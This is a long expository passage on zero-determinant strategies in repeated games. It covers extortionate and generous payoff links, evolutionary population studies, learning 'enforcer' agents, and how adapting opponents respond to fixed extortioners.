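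Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, derive such minimum values for a wide class of games. In the running game, their formula is (χ + 3)/(3χ + 1) for both extortionate and generous links. The minimum is 0.71 for χ = 2, 0.60 for χ = 3 and 0.42 for χ = 10, so a player needs less time to enforce a very unequal link than a mildly unequal one. Enforcing exact equality (χ = 1) requires an infinite game. For equalizers, Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, found a minimum equal to the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 1/3 here.

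Tit-for-tat, for example, guarantees equal payoffs in an endless game without errors. In short games, its first move alone can determine whether the link is extortionate or generous. If δ is 0.6, a tit-for-tat player who opens with defection enforces exactly the extortionate link with factor 3, because B's last move may go unanswered. A tit-for-tat player who opens with cooperation enforces the generous link with the same factor.

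Mistakes damage extortion more than they damage payoff links in general. Suppose A makes the wrong move in 5% of rounds of the endless game. A's share of cooperation then changes from 0.6y to 0.05 + 0.54y. The payoffs still lie on a line, because any strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move produces one in the donation game, but it is no longer the line A intended. An opponent who always defects now earns 0.15, and A loses 0.05. Exact extortion requires A never to cooperate after mutual defection, and a player who sometimes makes mistakes can't guarantee that. Dimou and McAvoy leave the robustness of payoff links to noise and misperception for future work.

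### Training an agent to enforce a link

Press and Dyson's players know the algebra for linking payoffs, but a learning agent usually starts with a random policy and has only its experience to learn from, perhaps in an environment much more complicated than a table of four payoffs. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues asked whether such an agent can find a payoff link by itself. In a stochastic game, the environment has a state that can change from round to round and affect the payoffs.

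The difficulty is that a link concerns long-run payoffs, which an agent learns about slowly and which depend on its opponent. McAvoy and colleagues replace it with a condition on pairs of adjacent rounds. Let Φ be the imbalance in a single round, meaning α times A's reward plus β times B's reward plus γ. In a game with no changing state, A enforces the link if there is an auxiliary function ψ, which gives a number to each of A's own actions, such that

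Φ(a, b) = ψ(a) − δE[ψ(a′)] − (1 − δ)E[ψ(a₀)]

for every pair of actions a and b. Here a′ is A's action in the next round, a₀ is A's opening action, and E stands for the expected value. The reason it works is the telescoping argument again. Summed over the game with each round properly weighted, the ψ terms from successive rounds cancel, the last term removes what is left of the first round, and the total imbalance comes to zero.

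In the running game, with an extortion factor of 3, the imbalance is A's reward minus three times B's. B's cooperation adds 6 to it: 3 from the benefit A receives and 3 from B's cost of 1, counted three times. A's cooperation subtracts 10, and A's defection changes nothing, so ψ is −10 if A cooperates and 0 if A defects. To cancel the 6 added each time B cooperates, A must, in a very long game, cooperate next time with probability 0.6, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. For equal payoffs, both amounts are 4, so A always cooperates after B does, and the strategy is tit-for-tat.

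This calculation is easy because B's effect on the imbalance doesn't depend on A's action. In other games, ψ can only approximate A's contribution. When the game has several states, ψ depends on the state as well as the action, and it can carry an imbalance over several rounds until A can correct it.

McAvoy and colleagues then turn the condition into a learning algorithm and call an agent that uses it an enforcer. The enforcer has two neural networks, one for its policy and one for ψ. After each pair of adjacent rounds, it calculates the difference between the two sides of the equation and adjusts both networks by gradient descent to reduce it. This resembles actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning, where one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are, except that ψ doesn't estimate future reward. The enforcer never tries to raise its own payoff, but it must observe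 both players' rewards to calculate the difference.

### What the enforcers learned

The first experiment used a prisoner's dilemma with Press and Dyson's payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, a δ of 0.99, and a target of equal payoffs. The enforcer played 100 opponents in succession, for an average of 100 rounds each. Each opponent had a random memory-one strategy that stayed fixed, and the enforcer kept what it had learned from one opponent to the next. It made roughly 10,000 small adjustments in total, which is not many by the standards of machine learning.

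Random opponents suit this training because a payoff link has to hold against everyone, so the opponents only need to provide a variety of situations. McAvoy and colleagues plotted the payoffs that the enforcer's strategy allowed against 10,000 further random opponents. Before training, these payoffs filled a broad area, and the strategy was easy to exploit. After training, they fell in a narrow band close to the line between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The agent had more or less rediscovered tit-for-tat without being told about reciprocity.

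In the two-state game, one player is red, the other is blue, and the coin on offer alternates between the two colours. Whoever picks up a coin gains 1, and the other player loses 2 if the coin was its colour. If both go for the coin, a fair toss decides who gets it. A cooperator takes only coins of its own colour, and a defector takes any coin. The players are in very different positions in each round, but averaged over both colours, the payoffs are exactly a quarter of those in the running game: 0.5 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 0.75 for a lone defector and −0.25 for a lone cooperator. The enforcer again learned to hold the two payoffs approximately equal.

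The sparse-reward game is a harder test of memory. After each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the players go through rounds in which no action earns a payoff. An enforcer that remembers only the previous round would seem to have forgotten what its opponent did by the time the dilemma returns. But it can use its own actions in the unrewarded rounds to record what happened.

This time the opponent was also learning, using policy gradient, a standard method that shifts an agent's policy towards whatever has earned it more reward. Over 100 runs, average payoffs rose slowly for both players. In some runs the pair soon reached mutual cooperation, and in others they struggled. McAvoy and colleagues examined the payoffs that the enforcer's strategy allowed in one of the poor runs and found that the strategy had already aligned the two players' payoffs. The selfish learner had failed to find the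 higher payoffs available to it.

The last experiment included an impossible target. It used a donation game with three actions, in which mild cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, while full cooperation lowers it by 2.5 and raises the other's by 4. The pair does best when both cooperate mildly, earning 2 each, compared with 1.5 each when both cooperate fully. The enforcer succeeded when the target was equal payoffs, and an opponent pursuing its own interest would have chosen mild cooperation.

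The researchers then set α, β and γ to 1, −2 and 2. These values define a generous link, under which the enforcer falls short of 2 by twice as much as its opponent does. No strategy can enforce this link. If the opponent fully cooperates in every round, the most the enforcer can give back is full cooperation, which leaves both with 1.5. Both then fall short of 2 by 0.5, but the link requires the enforcer to fall short by 1. After training, the possible payoffs still covered an area instead of a line, but the opponent's best option within that area was again mutual mild cooperation. An agent can therefore shape its opponent's incentives without reaching its exact target, although it then has less control over the payoffs along the way.

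### Asking an enforcer for extortion

McAvoy and colleagues report only targets with equal or generous payoffs, but the algorithm is not limited to these. An extortionate target has α = 1, β = −χ and γ equal to (χ − 1) times the mutual-defection payoff. With χ = 3 in the running game, this gives (1, −3, 0). The generous target with the same slope is (1, −3, 4), which differs only in γ. In the prisoner's dilemma of the first experiment, where mutual defection gives a payoff of 1, the extortionate target would be (1, −3, 2).

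Extortion can even be enforceable where generosity is not. Dimou and McAvoy show that a player can enforce a link in a long enough game if and only if it has one way of acting that keeps the imbalance at zero or below whatever the opponent does, and another that keeps it at zero or above. In the three-action game, no generous link through the payoff of 2 each with a factor above 1 passes this test, including the generous target. Extortion with a factor of 2 passes, because full cooperation by the enforcer keeps the imbalance negative against all three of the opponent's actions and defection keeps it at zero or above. A δ of about 0.86 would be enough to enforce it, and the experiment used 0.99.

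It seems likely, then, that an enforcer could learn to extort in these games, but this is an inference from the mathematics. McAvoy and colleagues report no run with an extortionate target, so their results don't show how quickly the algorithm would learn to extort, or whether their policy-gradient learner would give in. They also didn't pair two enforcers, because they wanted to measure how much control a single agent can have, and they argue that requiring both sides to use the same learning rule would be a strong assumption. They have a practical reason to prefer fairness too. Two extortioners who meet in the repeated prisoner's dilemma both end up defecting, while fair and generous strategies can support much more cooperation among themselves.

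An agent that can learn extortion may still have no reason to. Somebody has to choose the enforcer's three numbers, and an agent trained only on its own reward has no such target. Whether it would drift towards an extortionate link depends on its opponents and on how they learn. The enforcer results show that a developer who wanted an extorting agent would probably face few technical obstacles in small games, but they don't show that extortion arises when nobody has set it as a target.

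### How much can one player enforce?

Dimou and McAvoy later settled most of the remaining questions about enforcement in two-player games where each side has finitely many actions. They call a strategy autocratic if it holds the expected value of some chosen quantity at zero against every opponent. The condition that McAvoy and colleagues used guarantees this, but some autocratic strategies don't satisfy it. For example, suppose A's first action earns it −1 or −2, depending on what B does, and its second earns it 1 or 2 respectively. A can fix its own expected payoff at 0 by choosing each action with equal probability, yet no ψ satisfies the condition for every pair of actions. Dimou and McAvoy give a broader condition, stated in terms of A's probabilities instead of its realised actions, and prove that their results cover strategies of any complexity.

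Their main theorem is that a longer memory doesn't let A enforce anything new. A can enforce whatever a strategy with unlimited memory can by mixing between two fixed ways of acting. To choose the mixture, A needs only the opponent's last action and the probabilities A used in the last round. In games like the donation game, where each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs, A doesn't need those probabilities. The theorem covers only control over the payoffs, so a longer memory may still help with other things, such as defending against an extortioner.

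A can also guarantee that the payoffs stay on one side of a line, rather than exactly on it, by weighting positive and negative imbalances differently. Dimou and McAvoy try three weightings in an example based on a generous link in a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.95, and find that a selfish opponent does best by cooperating fully in all three. This makes extortion harder to detect, because an agent may be limiting what its opponent can get even if their payoffs show no fixed ratio.

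Agents that coordinate their actions can also jointly enforce a relation between their own payoffs and those of players outside their group, under the same conditions as a single player. Dimou and McAvoy mention algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs keep prices high together, as one setting where this could be relevant.

An agent that knows the payoffs may not need to learn. Dimou and McAvoy prove that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can determine whether a link is enforceable, find the smallest δ that allows it and produce a strategy that enforces it. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of actions. Learning is needed mainly when the agent doesn't know the game's rules or when the game has too many states to write down. McAvoy and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how often an agent can confine the payoffs to a line in these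 cases.

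## 2012 to 2013: evolution among fixed strategies turns against extortion

Extortioners can out-earn each opponent without extortion spreading, because players who copy success compare earnings across all games, including those between extortioners. A computer tournament in 2012 and three population studies in 2012 and 2013 examined how extortion fares when judged by these overall earnings.

### Winning matches and scoring points

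In a round-robin tournament, every strategy plays every other, and the organiser can rank them by matches won or by total score. Robert Axelrod ran the best-known round-robin tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma around 1980. Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a variant with 19 strategies, including an extortioner with a factor of 2 and a strategy that enforces a generous link. The ranks below come from *Overview of past Tournaments*, in the documentation for the open-source library Axelrod-Python. Generous tit-for-tat is a version of tit-for-tat that occasionally forgives a defection.

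| Strategy | Rank by score | Rank by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Generous payoff link | 1 | 16 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2 | 18 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 7 | 13 |
| Extortioner, factor 2 | 18 | 2 |

In the population models, players copy others with high average payoffs. Except in very small populations, this tournament's ranking by score is therefore a better guide to which strategies spread than who beat whom. In the online discussion of Press and Dyson's result, Dyson concluded from the tournament that "the strategy that is best for outcome is worst for evolution", which would follow if players copied whoever had just beaten them.

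The two rankings also differ in a much larger tournament. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduced the 2012 tournament and then ran one with 204 strategies, using Press and Dyson's payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. The same extortioner won 85% of its matches but came 200th in score, averaging 1.82 per round. Both players defected in 65% of its rounds. The generous strategy won no matches but came 31st, averaging 2.72.

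A tournament's result depends on which strategies enter, and those strategies stay the same throughout. A strategy that scores well by exploiting weak opponents keeps meeting them, whereas in an evolving population those opponents may disappear.

### Extortioners in the running game

The next table shows how the previous section's extortioner, who has a factor of 3 and returns cooperation with probability 0.6, fares against other strategies in the running game. *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) gives formulas for every row except the last. The last row is a mildly generous player, who always cooperates after its opponent cooperates and cooperates with probability 2/11 after its opponent defects. If the opponent's payoff is below 2, this player's payoff is below 2 by 1.5 times as much.

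| Opponent | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns | Opponent earns against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another extortioner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 12/13 ≈ 0.92 | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Mildly generous | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | 2 |

Two extortioners earn nothing from each other because each returns cooperation only 60% of the time, so any cooperation between them soon dies out.

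An extortioner and a win-stay, lose-shift player settle into a cycle that lasts 2.6 rounds on average. After mutual defection, the win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates while the extortioner defects. The win-stay, lose-shift player then switches to defection, and the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.6. Either way, they soon return to mutual defection. In each cycle, the extortioner gains 3 and loses an average of 0.6, for a net gain of 2.4, while the opponent loses 1 and gains an average of 1.8, for a net gain of 0.8. Dividing by 2.6 gives average payoffs per round of 12/13 for the extortioner and 4/13 for the opponent.

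So the extortioner outscores win-stay, lose-shift by three to one in every match between them. But in a large population with equal numbers of each, win-stay, lose-shift players average 1.15 and extortioners 0.46, because win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2 against each other, while extortioners earn 0 against each other. Win-stay, lose-shift also has the higher average in any other mixture, because it earns more than an extortioner does against either opponent (4/13 compared with 0 against an extortioner, and 2 compared with 12/13 against a win-stay, lose-shift player).

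Extortion can last among unconditional cooperators, who are easier to exploit. Each strategy spreads when rare, because a lone extortioner among cooperators earns 2.4 while they earn 2, and a lone cooperator among extortioners earns 0.8 while they earn 0. The two balance at one extortioner for every two cooperators, where everyone averages 1.6. A greedier form of extortion would be more common in such a mixture and leave everyone poorer. With a factor of 10, the balance would be nine extortioners to four cooperators, and everyone would average only about 0.79.

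This coexistence lasts only while no other strategy enters the population. In the one-to-two mixture, a defector would earn 2 and a win-stay, lose-shift player about 1.77, both more than the residents' 1.6.

### An equalizer among 1,024 players

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) studied how payoff-linking strategies fare in populations, also with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. Instead of an extortioner, their simulations followed the equalizer (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent's payoff at 2.

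This equalizer earns 27/11, or about 2.45, against win-stay, lose-shift and holds it to 2, so the equalizer wins every match between them. But every player, including another equalizer, earns 2 against an equalizer, so which strategy scores higher overall depends on what each earns against win-stay, lose-shift. An equalizer earns about 2.45 in that match, and another win-stay, lose-shift player earns 3.

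Adami and Hintze checked this with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. Win-stay, lose-shift eliminated the equalizer from every starting mixture they tried, including one with 90% equalizers.

They then simulated 1,024 individual players. In each step, every player made one move against each of eight others, and offspring of successful players replaced 0.1% of the population. On average, a player made about 500 moves against each opponent. Results averaged over 40 runs closely followed the equation, so the conclusion doesn't depend on infinitely long games or infinitely large populations.

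In a further simulation, everyone began as an equalizer, and each of a player's probabilities had a 1% chance of mutating to a random value. Over about 500 generations, the population moved to a strategy that usually maintains mutual cooperation and cooperates 42% of the time after mutual defection. Without mutation, the equalizer narrowly beats that strategy, earning 2.125 against it, while the strategy earns 2.11 against itself. Adami and Hintze's explanation for the different result with mutation is that an equalizer's mutants usually don't enforce a link, and the equalizer does badly against them if they tend to defect.

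They relied on algebra for extortioners. With these payoffs, two extortioners earn 1 each from each other, the payoff for mutual defection. An unconditional cooperator earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ) against an extortioner, which is 1.91 when the extortion factor χ is 3. A cooperator in a large population of extortioners therefore earns more than the extortioners do, and this advantage vanishes only as χ goes to infinity.

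The algebra shows that a population of extortioners can't keep out mutants, but not how often an evolving population would return to extortion. Selection can favour tit-for-tat, for example, even though it can't keep out every mutant either.

### Measuring extortion's share of time

Hilbe and colleagues addressed this by letting a population move through the whole four-dimensional cube of memory-one strategies. At each step, all M players use the same strategy. The computer draws a mutant strategy at random from the cube, calculates its probability of taking over, and either replaces the whole population with it or discards it. This simplification assumes mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears.

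The probability of taking over follows from the copying rule in the first section. In the running game with selection intensity 1, a single win-stay, lose-shift player among 99 extortioners takes over with a probability of about 0.27, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. A single extortioner among 99 win-stay, lose-shift players has almost no chance of taking over.

A random mutant's strategy is never exactly extortionate, so Hilbe and colleagues counted a population as extortionate if its strategy lay within a distance of 0.1 of an extortion strategy. They compared the share of time the population spent in this region with the region's volume, which is the share expected under neutral evolution. Always defect is 0.47 from the nearest extortion strategy, so a population that always defects isn't counted as extortionate.

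They ran the process for 10 million mutants at each of several population sizes, using the payoffs of the running game. Selection favoured extortioners, equalizers and payoff-linking strategies as a whole in very small populations, but disfavoured all three in populations of more than about ten.

Strategies similar to win-stay, lose-shift took their place. In populations of more than 20, the residents' strategy was within 0.5 of win-stay, lose-shift over 98% of the time, although that region makes up only 1.9% of the cube. Every strategy that enforces a payoff link is at least 1 away from win-stay, lose-shift, so the success of win-stay, lose-shift accounts for much of the decline in payoff links. Larger populations also earned higher average payoffs, because they cooperated more of the time.

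Hilbe and colleagues also tested the result with benefits of 3, 4 and 5 and several intensities of selection, and they replaced copying with a process in which an entire generation reproduces at once and then dies. Each time, extortion did well in small populations and badly in large ones. The population size at which selection stopped favouring it varied. With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, selection favoured extortioners in populations of up to about 20.

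### Why very small populations reward extortion

Players don't play against themselves, which matters a great deal in a small population. If a population of M players has one win-stay, lose-shift player and M − 1 extortioners with a factor of 3, the win-stay, lose-shift player meets only extortioners and averages 4/13. Each extortioner earns 12/13 from its one match with that player and nothing from its M − 2 matches with other extortioners, for an average of (12/13)/(M − 1).

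| Population size | Lone win-stay, lose-shift player | Each extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4/13 | 6/13 |
| 4 | 4/13 | 4/13 |
| 5 | 4/13 | 3/13 |
| 100 | 4/13 | less than 0.01 |

Extortioners and win-stay, lose-shift players earn the same in a population of 4, which is 1 plus the extortion factor χ. In general, they earn the same when the population size M is 1 + χ, because an extortioner earns χ times as much as its opponent but has to spread that gain over M − 1 matches. In larger populations, win-stay, lose-shift players earn more than extortioners in any mix of the two, since each one added gives the others another partner with whom they can earn 2.

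With only two players, each can imitate only the other, so the only thing that matters is who earns more. This favours an extortioner. In a large population, however, an extortioner's lead over one opponent has almost no effect on its rank in the population.

A very high extortion factor can keep extortioners ahead in a slightly larger population. Hilbe and colleagues give the example of a factor of 100 in a population of five, with three extortioners and two win-stay, lose-shift players. The extortioners average a payoff of 0.57 and the others 0.51. In an infinite population with the same proportions, the extortioners would average 0.45 and the others 0.81.

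To confirm the cause, Hilbe and colleagues reran the simulations and let players sometimes play against themselves. With this change, selection no longer favoured extortion in small populations, and strategies similar to win-stay, lose-shift were common at every population size.

### How extortioners help a population out of defection

Extortion can also raise cooperation, although extortioners are never the most common strategy in Hilbe and colleagues' contests among a few named strategies. When only always defect and win-stay, lose-shift are available in the running game, win-stay, lose-shift players earn more than defectors only if they make up more than half the population. A few of them among many defectors lose money and disappear, so the population can stay stuck at a payoff of 0 for a long time.

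When mutation introduces extortioners among defectors, both earn 0, so the extortioners' share can grow by chance alone. A win-stay, lose-shift player loses 0.5 against a defector but earns 4/13 against an extortioner with a factor of 3. Once these extortioners make up more than about 62% of the population and defectors the rest, a rare win-stay, lose-shift player has a positive payoff. The residents earn almost nothing, so win-stay, lose-shift spreads. When it is common, neither defectors nor extortioners can invade again.

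Hilbe and colleagues show this in runs with 100 players, a factor of 2 and a mutation rate of 5%. The population was stuck in defection without extortioners, but escaped and reached an average payoff close to 2 when they were included. The researchers compare extortion to a chemical catalyst because it makes a change possible without being part of the end product.

Tit-for-tat is slightly better than extortion at helping a population move from defection to cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players earn 1 from each other, so selection helps them displace defectors once there are a few of them, whereas extortioners can displace defectors only by luck. Both routes work only if the benefit of cooperation is more than twice the cost, since otherwise win-stay, lose-shift can't keep defectors out.

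### Why generous strategies persist

Hilbe and colleagues found that selection disfavours payoff links as a whole, but extortionate and generous links fare very differently. In a 2013 study, Stewart and Plotkin asked which links can resist every possible mutant. They called a resident strategy robust if no mutant has more than the neutral probability, 1/N, of replacing it in a population of N players.

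Suppose all residents enforce a generous link with factor f, so that when a mutant falls short of 2 by d, the resident it is playing falls short by f × d. For weak selection in a large population, Stewart and Plotkin's condition amounts to comparing the average payoffs of mutants and residents when mutants make up a third of the population.

- Mutants earn 2 − d in two-thirds of their games and at most 2 in the rest, so their average is at most 2 − 2d/3.
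- Residents earn 2 in two-thirds of their games and 2 − fd in the rest, so their average is 2 − fd/3.

The residents do at least as well as any mutant if their factor f is at most 2. In a finite population of N players, the limit is (2N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 1.97 for 100 players and 1.73 for 10. The mildly generous player in the table has a factor of 1.5, so it is robust at both sizes. The generous player in the previous section has a factor of 3, which is too generous to be robust.

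A generous strategy persists even though it loses every unequal match, because residents who use it earn the full 2 from each other and lose only to mutants, which are rare at first. A mutant gets less than 2 from almost everyone it meets unless it cooperates fully, in which case it gains no advantage.

The condition also applies to mutants with long memories. The proof's only assumption about how mutants play each other is that they can't average more than 2 each, which is true of any pair of players in this game, whatever they remember.

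Robust generous strategies can also displace extortioners. In the running game, the mildly generous player earns 2/7 against an extortioner, while another extortioner would earn 0. Against a generous player, another generous player earns 2 and an extortioner earns 6/7. Stewart and Plotkin proved that, under weak selection, in any population of more than two, some robust generous strategy has a better than neutral chance of replacing any payoff-linking strategy whose link doesn't pass through mutual cooperation.

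They tested it on 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players, using the running game's payoffs. All began with extortion and could adopt only payoff-linking strategies. On average, the populations moved steadily from extortion to generosity.

When Stewart and Plotkin allowed all memory-one strategies, their populations avoided extortion, as those of Hilbe and colleagues had. But all except very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have if payoffs had no effect. This is compatible with selection disfavouring payoff links in general. The robust generous strategies occupy such a small part of the strategy space that a population could spend 100 times as long near them as chance would predict and still spend most of its time elsewhere.

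The two groups agree about extortion. Their larger disagreement is about win-stay, lose-shift. Hilbe and colleagues found that it almost completely takes over large populations. Stewart and Plotkin found that it isn't robust, and identified a strategy with a better than neutral chance of replacing it, although selection strongly favoured strategies near it in their simulations too. Part of the difference probably comes from the simulation settings. For populations of 100, selection was 100 times as strong in Hilbe and colleagues' main simulation as in Stewart and Plotkin's. In contests among a few well-known strategies, Stewart and Plotkin found that the winner depended on population size, the mutation rate and which strategies were available. Generous strategies did particularly well when mutations were fairly frequent.

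Stewart and Plotkin offer another reason for generosity's success. A player with a modest generous factor f trails its opponent by only (f − 1) × d, or half of d when f is 1.5. This limited gap gives generous players a fairly consistent chance of replacing many kinds of residents. Win-stay, lose-shift players trail some opponents by much more, so their success as invaders varies more.

### Two populations and the Red King

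Extortioners never play each other if they belong to one population and their opponents belong to another. Hilbe and colleagues suggest buyers and sellers, or rulers and subjects, as examples. Their simulation used hosts and symbionts, which are organisms that live closely with a host.

Separate populations are not enough for extortion to last. Suppose extortionate hosts have led their symbionts to cooperate unconditionally. A host with an extortion factor of 3 then earns 2.4 in the running game. It would earn 3 by always defecting, so defecting hosts spread. The symbionts then have no reason to cooperate, and everyone ends up earning 0.

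The outcome changes if the hosts evolve much more slowly than the symbionts. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with its own group of 20 symbionts, for 2,000 host generations. All of them started as unconditional cooperators. When both sides evolved at the same speed, both moved towards always defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times as fast, they first raised their own payoffs by switching to less cooperative strategies. Later, the hosts evolved extortion and the symbionts went back to cooperating. The hosts' payoff rose above 2, while the symbionts earned almost nothing. In their preprint, Hilbe and colleagues report that the hosts took more than 90% of the gains over mutual defection.

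Speed matters because each group of symbionts adapts to its own host. Symbionts soon learn to defect against a host that always defects, leaving that host with nothing, but they soon learn to cooperate with a host that extorts. Selection among hosts therefore acts largely on what each host earns after its symbionts have adapted, when extortion does well.

Biologists call this the Red King effect, in which the side that evolves more slowly gets the larger share. The name is a counterpart to the Red Queen effect, an arms race in which each side has to keep adapting just to hold its position. Press and Dyson had described something similar for two individuals, where a fixed extortioner profits from an opponent who adapts. Slow evolution gives the host population the same advantage as commitment, although no host chooses to hold firm.

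The 90% figure comes from a typical run with one set of parameters, including a very large difference in speed. Hilbe and colleagues don't identify how much slower the hosts must be for extortion to appear, so the simulation shows that extortion can appear, but not how common it would be.

### What the results assume

Adami and Hintze's result assumes that players can't tell who they are facing. The two researchers relaxed this assumption by giving equalizers a tag, a visible mark that lets them recognise and cooperate with each other. Tagged equalizers drive out defectors if they start as more than 20% of the population. If their opponents can also recognise their own kind, and so cooperate with each other and defect against outsiders, the equalizers need to start as more than 69%. Adami and Hintze expected any advantage from tags to be short-lived, because opponents could evolve to imitate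 them. They also suggested that players with longer memories might recognise their own kind from behaviour alone.

Hilbe and colleagues' result for single populations assumes that there are more than about ten or twenty players, that anyone can meet anyone, and that mutants are drawn evenly from the memory-one strategies. Drawing them evenly means that few mutants are close to extortion. If someone kept introducing such strategies deliberately, extortion would be more common than in the simulations, although extortioners would still earn nothing from each other.

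Stewart and Plotkin's proof assumes weak selection and fixed payoffs. Their 2014 follow-up, *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, allowed payoffs to evolve along with strategies. A Penn Arts & Sciences news item, *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness*, reports that selfish strategies can be more successful under these conditions. The success of generosity is therefore less secure than the 2013 results alone suggest.

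All these studies also assume that strategies stay fixed during a game, so two extortioners who meet can't lower their factors or try cooperating first to see how the other responds.

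## From 2013: how an adapting opponent answers a fixed extortioner

In the population studies, extortion failed mainly because extortioners kept meeting each other. A fixed extortioner facing a single adapting opponent doesn't have this problem, but its earnings depend on how the opponent adapts. An opponent that patiently raises its own payoff ends up cooperating in every round. The extortioner earns much less against an opponent that ignores the future or holds out for better terms.

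### Full cooperation, one small step at a time

Player A is again the extortioner with factor 3, who returns B's cooperation with probability 0.6. B's best reply is still to cooperate always, which earns B 0.8 and A 2.4. A learner that changes its strategy a little at a time might get stuck before reaching that reply. Press and Dyson's simulated learners never got stuck, and in 2014 Jing Chen and Aleksey Zinger proved that no such learner would in a restricted set of prisoner's dilemmas. Mirani and McAvoy (2021) summarise the result in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* by saying that every path of selfish improvement against an upward-sloping payoff link leads to the highest payoffs for both players.

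*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) extended the proof to players who discount the future. In its model, B can adjust five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Raising any of the last four never lowers B's payoff. Raising the first sometimes does, but once the other four have gone up as far as they usefully can, cooperating more in the opening round also raises B's payoff. Against an extortioner, B therefore ends up cooperating in the first round and after every round in which it has cooperated, which amounts to always cooperating.

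The proof requires that players average a higher payoff from taking turns to defect than from mutual defection, as they do in the running game (1 compared with 0). Without such restrictions, Mirani and McAvoy found prisoner's dilemmas in which a selfish learner stops at a strategy that no small change improves, although a very different strategy would score higher. This can happen even with the restrictions if the fixed opponent doesn't enforce a payoff link. An agent that enforces an extortionate link only approximately therefore has no guarantee that its opponent will end up cooperating fully.

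Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, studied gradual change in whole populations. They described each payoff link by its slope and baseline, which is what a player earns against a copy of itself. In the running game, an extortioner's baseline is 0 and a generous player's is 2. The population moves towards the nearby mutants that do best against the current residents. In a very large population, a rare mutant meets only residents, so the population's first step is the same as a learner's first step against a fixed opponent.

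Suppose all residents extort with factor 3, and a mutant keeps the same slope but raises its baseline to 0.04. The mutant earns 0.01 against a resident, while the resident earns 0.03. In a large population the mutant spreads anyway, because residents earn 0 against each other. A mutant that changes only its slope gains nothing. The population therefore keeps its slope while its baseline climbs to 2, where everyone is generous and earns 2.

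A learner, B, facing a fixed extortioner, A, raises its baseline step by step as before, but A's baseline stays at 0, so B makes all the concessions. If B kept its slope throughout, it would end up as a generous player, earning 0.5 while A earned 1.5. If B can change its whole strategy, it goes on to cooperate unconditionally and earns 0.8.

### How patient the learner must be

A learner that evaluates each action by the reward in the same round will never cooperate with A, because defecting always earns 1 more in that round. Cooperating benefits the learner only by influencing what A does next.

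A's next move depends only on B's current one, so B can weigh each decision separately. Cooperating lowers B's payoff by 1 in the current round. It also raises the probability that A cooperates in the next round from 0 to 0.6, which adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to B's expected payoff in that round. If B multiplies next-round payoffs by a discount factor δ, it should cooperate when 1.8δ > 1, which means δ above about 0.56. Below that, B's best reply is to always defect, and both players get 0.

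A greedier extortioner returns cooperation less often and needs a more patient opponent. In the running game, an extortioner of this type with factor χ cooperates after B's cooperation with probability (χ + 3)/(3χ + 1), and the threshold is 1 divided by three times that probability.

| Extortion factor | Probability of returning cooperation | B cooperates if δ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 0.33 |
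| 2 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.97 |

An extortioner who knows how patient B is can work out how much to demand. If B's δ is 0.7, B will tolerate any extortion factor below about 5.9. If it is 0.99, as in the enforcer experiments of McAvoy and colleagues, the limit is above 260. So patience makes a learner easier to exploit, though it also makes cooperation possible.

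How quickly A responds also matters. The strategy (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0) enforces the same link with factor 3, but spreads its response over several rounds. B's cooperation raises A's chance of cooperating by 0.3 in the next round, 0.15 in the one after, and so on. These increases add up to the same 0.6, but B has to wait longer for them, so the threshold rises from 0.56 to 0.71.

Miyagawa and colleagues' theorem has no separate patience threshold because it assumes that A has designed its link for discounted payoffs. A returns cooperation with probability 0.6/δ, which exactly offsets B's discounting and keeps the factor at 3. If A instead keeps the probability at 0.6, and both players' payoffs are discounted at δ = 0.9, full cooperation gives B 0.62 and A 2.46, an effective factor of about 4. When δ is below the threshold of 0.56, the line slopes downwards, so B loses by cooperating while A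 gains.

A learner can be patient, giving later rewards a lot of weight, and still be naive, treating its opponent as part of a fixed environment. Extortion works only against learners that are both. An impatient learner defects, and one that treats the extortioner's strategy as changeable has a reason to bargain. The agents trained to extort in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also exploit patient, naive learners.

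### People against extortioners

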